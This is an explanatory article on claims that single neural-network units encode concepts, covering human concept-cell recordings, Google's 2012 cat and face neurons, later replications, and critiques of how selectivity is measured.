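# Single-neuron concept claims: the cat neuron, the sentiment neuron and CLIP's multimodal neurons

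## What it means to say that one neuron encodes a concept

A single-neuron concept claim is the claim that one unit of a neural network encodes something people have a word for, such as cats, praise or a particular person. Three such claims became widely known. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) reported that a Google network trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos had one neuron that responded to human faces and another to cat faces. In 2017 OpenAI reported that a network trained to predict the text of Amazon product reviews had one neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that some neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, each respond to one person or idea across photographs, drawings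 and written words.

A neuron is a unit in a network that computes one number, called its activation, for a given input. The same neuron might have an activation of 3.1 on a photograph of a cat and 0 on a photograph of a bus. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. An early layer of an image network might have neurons that respond to edges, and a late layer might have neurons that respond to eyes or wheels. Convolutional networks run the same small detector over every part of an image, and in these networks "one neuron" usually means one such detector, or channel. People say that a neuron fires when its activation passes a threshold, which the experimenter chooses.

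Suppose a researcher shows an image network 1,000 photographs, 100 of them with a cat, and one neuron's activation averages 4.0 on the cat photographs and 0.5 on the rest. That difference is the neuron's selectivity. If the neuron fires on 80 photographs and 60 of those show cats, its precision, the share of its firings that are for cats, is 75 per cent. Its recall, the share of cat photographs on which it fires, is 60 per cent. Precision depends heavily on how common cats are in the test. This neuron fires on 20 of the 900 catless photographs, or about 2.2 per cent. In a collection of 100,000 photographs with only 100 cats, the same rates would produce about 2,200 false alarms and 60 hits, so precision would fall below 3 per cent even though the neuron is unchanged.

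A linear classifier, or probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total. The researcher fits the weights to labelled examples. A cat probe might add twice neuron 12's activation to half of neuron 40's, subtract neuron 77's, and predict "cat" if the total exceeds 5. A probe that uses only one neuron is equivalent to a threshold on that neuron's activation.

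Unlike probes, ablation and steering interfere with the network. Ablation removes a neuron's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. A researcher might zero neuron 12, for example, and count how many more cats the network misses. Steering sets the neuron to a chosen value to see how the output changes. A researcher might hold a sentiment neuron at a high value while a language model writes a review, then check whether the review is favourable. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as cats and traffic lights. The usual explanation is that networks have more things to represent than they have neurons.

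### The grandmother cell

The idea of a neuron for a concept is older than any of these networks, and its best-known name, the "grandmother cell", began as a joke. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* for trouble with his mother. As Barwich (2019) retells it in *The Value of Failure in Science*, the surgeon finds and removes the brain cells that encode the mother. The patient still understands what a mother is, but has lost every association with his own, and the surgeon turns next to the cells that encode grandmothers.

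In Lettvin's story, the surgeon removes several thousand cells. Popular retellings have reduced the number, and in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) he removes just one. "Grandmother cell" now usually means a strict pairing of one neuron with one concept, which is not in Lettvin's story. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had meanwhile seriously proposed a similar idea, which he called "gnostic units".

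Barwich points out that the term "grandmother cell" left it unclear whether such a cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general. Claims about artificial neurons have the same ambiguity. A cat neuron would stand for a category, a Spider-Man neuron for an individual, and a sentiment neuron for a quality that comes in degrees, so a test that suits one may not suit the others.

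### Recordings from human patients

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can record individual cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used such wires in eight patients, over 21 sessions, to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is central to memory. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones a cell responded to. Then they showed three to eight different views of the subject of each of those pictures. A test session had about 89 pictures, each shown six times for one second.

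The recordings covered 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons. The other 650 were "multi-units", each the mixed signal of neighbouring cells that the wires could not separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting average and it produced at least two spikes. By that standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture.

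The researchers then tested whether a unit responded to a person or only to a particular photograph. They varied a firing threshold and plotted, at each setting, the share of the person's pictures above the threshold against the share of all other pictures above it. The area under that curve equals the chance that a random picture of the person draws a stronger response than a random picture of anything else, so it ranges from 0.5 for a unit that can't distinguish the person to 1 for a unit that does so perfectly. A unit passed if its area exceeded those for 99 randomly assembled groups of pictures. Fifty-one units passed, 38 of them for particular people. Their median area was 0.94, but the lowest was 0.76, well below what a dedicated detector would score.

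A hippocampal cell in one patient responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own and to almost none of the others in a set of 87. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

Later writing about artificial neurons often cites the Halle Berry cell, which was unusual in responding to her written name as well as to pictures of her. The team tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions and found eight units that responded selectively to a person and to that person's name. These were 6 per cent of the responsive units and under 1 per cent of all units recorded. A later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found a larger share. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27 per cent) also responded to the matching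 name.

### How many things one cell responds to

Quian Quiroga's team did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Their 2005 paper gives three reasons for caution. First, eight of the 51 units responded to more than one person or object. Second, half an hour of pictures covers only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. Third, the researchers found pictures that drove these cells in that short time, which suggests that each cell responds to several people or objects. In *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) granted that the cells could in principle be called grandmother cells, but argued that this extreme interpretation was unlikely.

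The Aniston cell itself supports them. When the team repeated the experiment the next day with more pictures related to Aniston, the cell also fired in response to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The researchers described this in a Scientific American article and added that they often find neurons that respond to more than one concept. The article's headline, *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, contradicted this.

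*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) used 1,425 units from 11 patients to estimate sparseness, the fraction of all the things a person recognises that make a given neuron respond. If a cell responds to r of S pictures, and every sparseness was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an expected sparseness of (r + 1)/(S + 2). For a cell that responds to one of 100 pictures, that is about 2 per cent. For a cell that responds to none of them, it is still about 1 per cent, or about 100 objects for someone who recognises 10,000. So a hundred pictures cannot show that a cell has only one preferred object, even if it responds to only one of them.

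Waydo and colleagues narrowed the estimate by pooling the cells in each session, and arrived at an average of 0.54 per cent. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, as they assumed, a cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them, and a typical object would activate about five million of the region's billion or so neurons.

They regard the figure as an upper bound, because electrodes miss cells that stay silent and because the patients saw familiar subjects, which may draw more responses. The figure also depends on how a response is defined. With a threshold of three standard deviations instead of five, the average rises to 1.2 per cent, or 120 to 360 objects. The cells probably also differ a good deal in how selective they are. At 0.54 per cent, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, responding to about 18 pictures between them. The recordings averaged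 eight units and 16 pictures, so the cells that did respond probably each responded to more pictures than the average suggests.

Researchers still disagree about what the things that activate a single cell have in common. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, think they are associated in memory. They cite a cell that fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* instead proposes that a cell responds to whatever faces or objects fall within one region of a space of visual features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that one study in this line of research showed each picture only once and accepted weak responses, and that the cells fired too late for visual perception. They add that conceptual links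 between the faces could explain the same tuning. This last point is fair, but personal association can be used to explain almost any pair after the fact, and anyone labeling an artificial neuron may be tempted to explain its responses in the same way.

### Four questions inside "encodes"

The claims about artificial neurons drew openly on this work. Le and colleagues cite the grandmother-neuron conjecture as their inspiration, and OpenAI wrote that CLIP's Spider-Man neuron bore "a remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron. Researchers also adopted the verb "encodes", which conflates four questions that need different tests.

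| Question | Test | A neuron that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the neuron fire for the concept? | Recall, on labelled examples of the concept in many forms | Fires for tabby cats and misses black ones |
| Does it fire for little else? | Precision and selectivity, on a wide sample of other inputs | Fires for cats and for traffic lights |
| Is it enough to read the concept off, or to produce it? | For reading, a classifier that sees only this neuron; for producing, steering | Gives a weak hint of "cat" that is useful only alongside fifty other neurons |
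| Does the network need it? | Ablation | Has near-duplicates elsewhere in the layer |

Measuring recall requires counting the misses. A gallery of the images that excite a neuron most contains no misses, because the neuron fired on every image in it. Such galleries are also a poor guide to precision, because they leave out the weaker firings, which may be far more numerous. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal cell with a very selective response to a picture of Stonehenge. That picture accounted for 45 per cent of the cell's spikes in the session, and the rest came during the other 11 pictures or between trials.

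Comparing a neuron with a probe on the whole layer shows whether the neuron alone is enough to read off a concept. If the probe does much better, the neuron holds only part of the layer's information about that concept. Researchers could work out which person a patient was looking at from the firing of human medial temporal neurons, though generally not which picture of that person. They used groups of cells, so the result does not show that any one cell would be enough. The recordings also provide no evidence that activating the cells would produce a concept, because the researchers only recorded the cells' activity and never set it.

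Lettvin's surgeon was testing whether a concept's neurons are needed. The nearest equivalent in people is damage to the whole region. In the best-known case, surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the patient H.M.'s brain. He could no longer form new memories, yet he performed much like other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. So if concept cells matter, they matter more for memory than for recognising what is in a picture. An ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing which task was tested, because a neuron can be needed for one task and not for another.

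In an artificial network, a researcher can remove exactly one neuron and run the same inputs again, which no neuroscientist can do with a patient. If performance does not drop, other neurons may be carrying the same information. If it does drop, the researcher has to check that it drops more for cats than for everything else, and more than it would after removing a random neuron. A neuron can also detect cats with high precision and recall while the network hardly uses it, because later layers give it almost no weight. Conversely, a network may depend on a neuron that detects nothing well by itself, because later layers combine it with many others.

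## The face and cat neurons Google reported in 2012

In 2012 the usual way to build a face detector was to collect many photographs, have people mark the faces, and train on the result. Le and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled images. Their question came from the grandmother-neuron idea and from an interest in how infants learn. If the network succeeded, a baby might in principle learn to group faces just from seeing many of them, without teaching or reward.

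Most earlier networks trained without labels had learned to detect only edges and blobs. One had learned to detect faces, but its training pictures all showed faces that were lined up, so people had already done much of the sorting. Le and colleagues suspected that researchers had been using networks and images that were too small. They gave their own network a billion adjustable weights, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time, and trained it on one colour frame, 200 pixels square, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. When they ran an existing face detector over 100,000 random patches, each 60 pixels square, it found faces in fewer than 3 per cent.

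### How the network learned without labels

The network was a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder turns an image into a set of activations and then tries to rebuild the image from them, so the image itself serves as the answer key. "Sparse" means that training also favours having few neurons active at once. (Interpretability researchers now mostly use the term for a second network that they train on the activations of a first. This one worked directly on pixels.)

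Its nine layers formed three stages with the same three-layer structure, and each stage passed its output to the next. Each neuron in a stage's first layer computed a weighted sum over an 18-by-18-pixel patch of its input. Each neuron in the second layer pooled a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of first-layer neurons by taking the square root of the sum of their squared activations. The third layer evened out contrast by subtracting the average activation of the surrounding neurons and dividing by how active they were overall.

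In *Tera-scale deep learning*, a talk about the project, Le (2012) illustrated pooling with a small example. One filter detects an edge at one location, and a second filter detects the same edge slightly to the side. When the edge is at the first location, the filters' activations are 1 and 0, and the pooled value is √(1² + 0²) = 1. When the edge moves to the second location, the activations are 0 and 1, and the pooled value is still 1, so the pooling neuron responds to the edge in either place. With three rounds of pooling, neurons near the top can tolerate larger changes in what they respond to.

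The network's filters did not share weights across positions, so it was not convolutional. "One neuron" therefore means a single unit with its own weights, tied to one region of the image. A face neuron of this kind can respond only to a face within that region.

Training adjusted the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, added up over all training images x:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

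The first term is the reconstruction error. W₁ᵀx is the list of filter activations for the image, W₂ turns that list back into pixels, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between those pixels and the original. The second term is the sparsity penalty. Hⱼ selects the filters that pooling neuron j covers, so each square root is very nearly that neuron's activation, and the penalty sums these over all the pooling neurons. The tiny constant ε keeps the square root smooth near zero. The team set λ, the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error, to 0.1. Each of the three stages had its own version of this objective, and the team trained all three together to minimize the sum.

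The reconstruction term and the penalty each rule out a useless solution that the other would allow. A network trained only on the penalty could set every weight to zero and have no activity. Le, Karpenko and colleagues had introduced the reconstruction term to prevent this in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*. An older method prevented it by forcing all the filters to be mathematically independent of one another, which is impossible when there are more filters than input values. A network with that many filters, trained only on reconstruction, could reconstruct images perfectly by copying pixels without finding any structure in them, which the penalty discourages.

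The penalty also affects which filters end up in the same pool. Two filters that each have an activation of 1 add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty if they are in different pools, but only √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, if they are in the same pool. Training therefore favours pools whose filters respond to the same images, such as the same edge in slightly different positions. The objective has no term for faces, cats or any other human category, so a face neuron could arise only because faces recur in the images.

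A copy of the network was too large for one machine, so the team spread each copy over 169 machines. They divided the training data into five portions and ran one copy on each, with central servers combining the updates. The cluster had 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores, and training took three days.

### How the researchers found the neurons

Le and colleagues used labels only after training. They assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They resized the images to fill the input area of the top neurons. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations on the test set, and recorded its accuracy as a face detector at the best threshold. They then reported the most accurate neuron.

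The face neuron classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly. Labelling every image as having no face would have been correct for 64.8 per cent, because most of the images had no face.

The team noticed that pets and body parts were the most common objects in the YouTube frames, so they then searched for neurons that responded to cats and human bodies. The cat test had 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 distractors from ImageNet. The body test used black-and-white photographs from a pedestrian-detection benchmark. Both tests had the same proportion of positive images as the face test, so always answering "no" would again score 64.8 per cent.

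| Accuracy on the test images (%) | Faces | Bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron before training (random weights) | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best first-layer neuron | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best neuron, trained without the contrast layers | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best neuron | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

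These figures come from the paper's main table. In the text, Le and colleagues give slightly different figures of 76.7 per cent for bodies, 74.8 per cent for cats and 67.2 per cent for the best linear filter on cats. They do not explain the differences, which are too small to matter.

Picking the best of many neurons and thresholds inflates a score, especially when researchers pick them using the same images they report the score on. The random-weights row suggests the effect is small here. On faces, the best neuron in the untrained network beat always answering "no" by only 2.2 points, compared with 16.9 points after training.

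The linear filters are harder to beat. Each filter is a patch cut from a training image, and its score on a test image is how closely the two match. The best of 100,000 patches reached 74.0 per cent on faces, so a single patch achieves more than half of the face neuron's gain over always answering "no", presumably because the face photographs look alike in framing and pose. On cats, the best patch gains only about 3 points and the neuron about 10, so patch matching accounts for a smaller share of the cat neuron's gain, although that gain is smaller than the face neuron's.

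The face and cat tests also took their positive images from one collection and their distractors from another, so a neuron's score could have been inflated by differences between the collections. Scores could also have been too low, because ImageNet contains photographs of people and cats, and Le and colleagues do not describe removing them from the distractors. If a neuron correctly fired on one of those photographs, the test would have counted it as an error.

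Google's researchers searched for the single neuron that best detected each concept, and they would have found a best one even if the network had spread its information about faces over hundreds of neurons. They did not compare that neuron with a classifier that used all the neurons to detect faces or cats, nor did they remove it or set its value to see what would change. The accuracy figures therefore measure how selectively these neurons respond to faces or cats, but not whether one neuron held most of what the network had learned about the concept or whether the network needed that neuron.

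### Further tests of the face neuron

To check that the neuron depended on faces in the training images, Le and colleagues removed every image in which an automatic face detector found a face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy on the face test fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent, slightly below that of the best linear filter. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that the network had learned something about faces in particular. But 72.5 per cent is still 7.7 points better than always answering "no", so either a network can pass some of the test without having seen a face, or the detector missed enough faces for the network to learn from.

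They also tested the neuron on ten face images that they shifted and resized, and on ten sequences of photographs of people turning their heads. Slides for Le and colleagues' conference talk list shifts of up to 20 pixels, sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and turns of up to 90 degrees. From the neuron's average response in each condition, they concluded that it was robust to all three changes. A template would respond poorly to a turning head, so this counts against the neuron matching one picture. But ten faces are very few, and an average can hide a failure on some of them. The experiment also included no other round or symmetrical objects, so it could not show whether the neuron would respond to those too.

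Finally, the team used two methods to see what each neuron responds to most. They collected the 48 test images that activated the face neuron most strongly. They also used optimisation to create an image, repeatedly adjusting its pixels to increase the neuron's activation while holding the image's overall strength fixed. Researchers now call this feature visualization. The result looked like a blurry face for the face neuron and a blurry cat's face for the cat neuron. Le and colleagues noted that the top test images may rank highly partly because of noise, and that optimisation can get stuck on an image that activates the neuron more than similar images do but less than some others would. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but only about the neuron's strongest responses.

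Le and colleagues report the cat neuron's accuracy, 74.8 per cent, and the pictures. They do not report training the network without cats or testing the neuron on shifted and rotated cats, so the accuracy figure is most of the quantitative evidence for the neuron.

### What 74.8 per cent accuracy means for the cat neuron

The best cat neuron in the network classified 74.8 per cent of the 28,409 images correctly, which means it made about 7,159 errors. A detector that always answered "no" would make 10,000 errors, one for each cat, so the neuron made about 28 per cent fewer.

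An error can be a missed cat or a false alarm. Le and colleagues published histograms of the neuron's activations but no hit rate, so the split between the two is unknown. Suppose the neuron fired for 60 per cent of the cats. It would then miss 4,000, and the other 3,159 errors would be false alarms, on about 17 per cent of the 18,409 distractors. About two-thirds of its firings in the test set would be for cats, which looks respectable.

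Cats make up a far smaller share of most image collections. In 10,000 images of which 100 show cats, the same neuron would fire on 60 of the cat images and about 1,700 of the 9,900 others. Only about 3 per cent of the images it fired on would show cats. Its accuracy would be about 83 per cent, while always answering "no" would be 99 per cent accurate.

The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends on it:

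| Assumed share of cats caught | Share of distractors that set it off | Share of firings that are right, if 1% of images show cats |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 26% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 60% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 28% | 3% |

The hit rate cannot have been much below 30 per cent, because missing more than 7,159 cats would exceed the total number of errors. Given the published accuracy, the neuron could have missed most cats and rarely fired on anything else, or it could have fired on most cats and on more than a quarter of everything else. In either case, most of its firings would be wrong in a collection where cats are this rare.

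This calculation may understate how well the neuron can detect cats when they are rare, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best when 35 per cent of the images showed cats. A higher threshold would miss more cats but produce fewer false alarms, and might do considerably better. The top test images suggest that the strongest activations were mostly for cats. Even so, an accuracy of 74.8 per cent does not mean that the neuron is right three times out of four when it fires.

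### The ImageNet result came from the whole network

The same paper reports a second result, which many readers confused with the first. Le and colleagues used their method to sort ImageNet photographs into about 20,000 categories and reached 15.8 per cent accuracy, a 70 per cent relative improvement over the best earlier result they knew of, 9.3 per cent. Random guessing would score below 0.005 per cent.

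The ImageNet classification used the whole network, not a single neuron. The team first trained a network without labels on YouTube and ImageNet images. They then added a classifier for each category on top of the highest layer and trained these classifiers on ImageNet's labels. Finally, they used the labels to adjust the weights throughout the network, so any cat neuron from the first stage may not have remained one. The training took a week on 2,000 machines, which was longer and on more machines than the search for a face neuron.

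Le and colleagues also tested how much the unlabelled images contributed by training the same network from random weights on labelled images alone. It reached 13.6 per cent, so 4.3 of the 6.5 points gained over the earlier record came without unlabelled training, which added the other 2.2. Unlabelled training mattered more on an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, where the network scored 16.1 per cent without it and 19.2 per cent with it. The previous best on that version was 16.7 per cent.

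Later in 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. Its first guess was right about 60 per cent of the time. In their slides, Le and colleagues had reported just over 50 per cent for their own method on 1,000 categories, though these may not have been the same ones. A much smaller network trained on labels had apparently done better, so it is hard to attribute success at recognising objects to the kind of learning that produced the cat neuron.

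### How Google and the press described the findings

The paper is mostly about faces, and its abstract mentions cats once. Le and colleagues describe the network as "sensitive to" cat faces and the neurons as "selective for high-level concepts". They also make the stronger claim that the network "learns" the concepts of faces, cat faces and human bodies. The press later used even stronger language, which had some basis in the paper.

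Google's own announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), was about cats, the concept with the lowest score of the three. Dean and Ng, two members of the team, wrote that one artificial neuron had learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats, which is a fair description. They added that the network had "discovered" what a cat looked like from unlabelled stills, and compared it to a "newborn brain" watching YouTube for a week. The network saw separate still frames, not video, and the paper gives three days of training, though the conference slides also give a week. They reported the 70 per cent improvement on ImageNet as a result of the same network and explained that this result relied on both unlabelled images and a smaller set of labelled ones. They did not give the cat neuron's accuracy.

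They also wrote "cats" instead of the paper's "cat faces". The test pictures came from a collection made for detecting cats' heads, so nobody had measured how the neuron responded to a cat seen from behind. Jeff Dean told the *New York Times* that the network probably had other neurons for side views of cats.

*How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012) made the finding famous. The number in the headline is wrong, because the cluster had 16,000 processor cores but only 1,000 machines. Markoff wrote that the network had "taught itself to recognize cats", and quoted Dean as saying it "basically invented the concept of a cat". Markoff reported the ImageNet result immediately afterwards, describing it as "roughly doubling" accuracy on 20,000 kinds of object. The actual increase was 1.7-fold, and the improved system still misclassified 84 per cent of the images. Markoff did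 not mention that this system had learned from labels, or give any accuracy for the cat neuron.

Some of the wording also credits the network with choices that the researchers made. Markoff asked what "Google's brain" did with 10 million images and answered that it "looked for cats". The network was reconstructing pixels, and the researchers looked for cats by scoring every neuron on labelled cat pictures. Markoff also wrote that the system had "assembled a dreamlike digital image of a cat", but the researchers produced that image by optimisation after choosing the neuron. ShortList wrote in *Google's computer brain watches cat videos* that the first thing the network "chose to do" was teach itself to recognise cats.

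The BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* opened by wrongly reporting that Google had trained a network "to recognise cats", which was not its training objective. Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats* correctly explained that the researchers had tested the network with cat pictures after training. The trade site Netimperative printed the accuracy figures for faces, bodies and cats, but in a sentence that omitted the 64.8 per cent baseline, so a reader could easily take 74.8 per cent for a much stronger result than it was.

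Several reports treated the network's resemblance to the brain as a discovery. Markoff wrote that it "appeared to closely mirror" biologists' theories about neurons that detect significant objects. But Le and colleagues had started from those theories, built the network along lines that some neuroscientists propose for the visual system, and then searched for the neuron that best fitted the description. Finding one showed that such a neuron can arise without labels, which was new and surprising at the time, but it was weak evidence that brains work the same way. Andrew Ng was more careful in the same article, calling the comparison between the network's weights and the brain's synapses "a loose and frankly awful analogy". He also doubted that making existing algorithms bigger would be enough, saying "my gut feeling is that we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet."

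## How the face and cat neurons fared in later tests

### Repeating the experiment with fewer machines

Google's experiment needed 1,000 machines, which few other researchers had. Later in 2012, Coates, Karpathy and Ng found face detectors using only 30 machines (*Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*). The check was not fully independent, because Ng had worked on both projects.

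They cut 57 million greyscale patches, each 32 pixels square, at random from 1.4 million YouTube thumbnails. They estimated that far fewer than one patch in a thousand contained a well-framed face. They used clustering instead of an autoencoder. They first learned 6,400 filters, chosen so that a scaled copy of a single filter would match each small piece of a patch as closely as possible. They then grouped filters that looked alike and took the strongest response in each group, so that a group could respond to an edge in several positions. Clustering the groups' responses across whole patches gave 150,000 higher-level features.

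They scored each feature on labelled pictures by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across recall levels. The best face feature, learned without labels, scored 86 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a linear classifier trained on the pixels of labelled faces. Nobody fitted a linear classifier to all 150,000 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the network's information about faces the best feature held.

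The random cropping removed one possible explanation for Google's result, that people filming videos tend to center faces in the frame. The study covered only faces and left other kinds of object as an unsolved problem.

Coates, Huval and colleagues, again including Ng, replicated the work more closely in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). They rebuilt the nine-layer autoencoder on three machines with graphics processors, trained it on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, and searched for the best neuron as Google's team had done. They also trained a much larger version on 16 machines.

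| Accuracy of the best neuron (%) | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: 1 billion weights | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Replication, 2013: 1.8 billion weights | 88.2 | 80.2 | 73.0 |
| Replication, 2013: 11.2 billion weights | 86.5 | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| Replication, 2013: untrained network | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Always answering "no", 2013 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |

The face neuron scored higher than its original counterpart, and the cat neuron scored slightly lower than its counterpart. The best neurons in the untrained network scored barely higher than always answering "no" would, so picking the best of many neurons cannot explain the other scores.

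Surprisingly, the best neurons in the larger network, which had six times as many weights, were less selective for all three categories. Le and colleagues had blamed small networks for the earlier failures to find such neurons. The cat neuron's lead over always answering "no" shrank from 8.3 points to 4.7, even though the larger network had more than twice as many neurons at each location and so more chances to produce a good one by luck. Coates and colleagues found that further tuning helped slightly, and suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis. A larger network might also divide a category among more neurons, so that each covers less of it. Coates and colleagues did not report a classifier fitted to the whole layer, which could have tested that idea.

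### Random combinations of neurons

Google's evidence included both accuracy and a gallery of the test images that activated each neuron most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether such galleries show anything special about single neurons. They gave every neuron in a layer a random weight, added up the weighted activations, and collected the images with the highest totals. Such a weighted combination is called a direction.

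They tried this on a network trained to read handwritten digits and on AlexNet, an image network that Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained on labelled photographs and published in 2012. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the top images for single neurons. For example, one random direction in the digit network responded most strongly to digits with a loop at the lower left.

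The images that score highest on a given direction, meaning a weighted sum of neuron activations, tend to resemble one another because the network already gives similar images similar activations. Suppose a layer has three neurons, whose activations are about 3, 0 and 2 on photographs of cats, 0, 4 and 1 on buses, and 1, 1 and 0 on flowers. With random weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, cats score about 3.1, flowers 0.3 and buses 0, so the highest-scoring images are cats. With weights of −0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, buses score highest instead.

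Many arbitrary combinations of neurons would therefore be expected to produce a coherent set of top images, so such a set can't show that one neuron is dedicated to cats. The 48 top images for the 2012 face neuron have the same weakness. The accuracy scores avoid it because they count misses and false alarms across the whole test set, but they lack a similar control, since nobody reported how well the best of many random directions in Google's network would have detected faces.

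Szegedy and colleagues concluded more broadly that meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units". Their evidence for this is thin, because they judged the galleries by eye, published only a few rows of images, and did not measure precision or recall for either neurons or directions. A single neuron could still be much more selective than a typical random direction, even if both their galleries look coherent.

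In the same paper, the researchers tested Google's network, which they called QuocNet after Quoc Le. They trained a classifier to recognise cars from the activations in the network's last layer, leaving the network unchanged. They then searched for the smallest change to the pixels of a car photograph that would make the classifier label it "not a car". The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered photographs look almost the same as the originals. They measured the changes for AlexNet, where the typical pixel moved by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

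The test involved cars and a classifier that used many neurons, so it did not directly show that the face or cat neuron could be fooled. But it does limit what we can conclude from the 2012 robustness tests, because a detector can tolerate shifted, resized and turning faces and still fail on a change too small for a person to notice. Simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits failed in the same way, so the weakness is not specific to single neurons or even to deep networks.

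### Stricter measures of selectivity

By the late 2010s, researchers had reported many "object detectors" inside image networks, but they did not agree on how to measure selectivity. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several measures to the same neurons. They recorded about 5,200 neurons in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

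One popular measure takes the 60 images that activate a neuron most and computes the share that belong to a single class. Zhou and colleagues had called a neuron an object detector if that share exceeded 75 per cent. A second measure compares the neuron's mean activation on one class, a, with its mean activation on everything else, b. The index is (a − b)/(a + b), which is 0 when the means are equal and 1 when the neuron responds only to that class.

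These measures can disagree completely. Here are three invented neurons, tested on 100 photographs of cats and 900 of other things:

| Activations | Index of averages | Cats among the top 10 images | Cats caught with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1.0 on every cat, 0.9 on everything else | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| B: 1 on every cat, 5 on ten traffic lights, 0 on the rest | 0.89 | 0% | 0% |
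| C: 5 on ten cats, 0 on everything else | 1.00 | 100% | 10% |

Neuron A separates cats from everything else perfectly, but its index is close to zero because the gap between its responses to cats and to other images is small compared with its average responses. Neuron B has a high index, but its strongest responses are all to traffic lights. Neuron C scores well on both popular measures but misses nine in ten cats.

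The measures conflicted in similar ways for real neurons. One neuron in AlexNet had an index of 0.94 for a class that made up only 11 of its top 100 images. Another had an index of about 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

The paper's main example is a neuron that seems to detect monarch butterflies. Monarchs made up 59 of its top 60 images, and its index was 0.92. But the test set had 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images includes about 5 per cent of the monarchs. Seventy-two monarchs did not activate the neuron at all.

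Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in many other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the best "informedness", which is recall minus the share of other images that activate the neuron. The butterfly neuron's best score was 0.82. It did not respond to 6 per cent of monarchs, so its recall was at most 94 per cent, and at most 12 per cent of other images can have passed the threshold. With 720,000 images, that allows up to about 86,000 false alarms, against fewer than 1,200 butterflies. The paper reports that more than 99 per cent of the neuron's firings were false alarms, though its other figures imply a slightly lower share.

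That figure is a harsh standard, because there were 580 other images for every monarch. A more telling result is that no neuron in the sample could detect more than 8 per cent of the images in any class without a false alarm. A single odd or mislabelled photograph can ruin that score, but the team found much the same pattern when they allowed 5 per cent of firings to be wrong.

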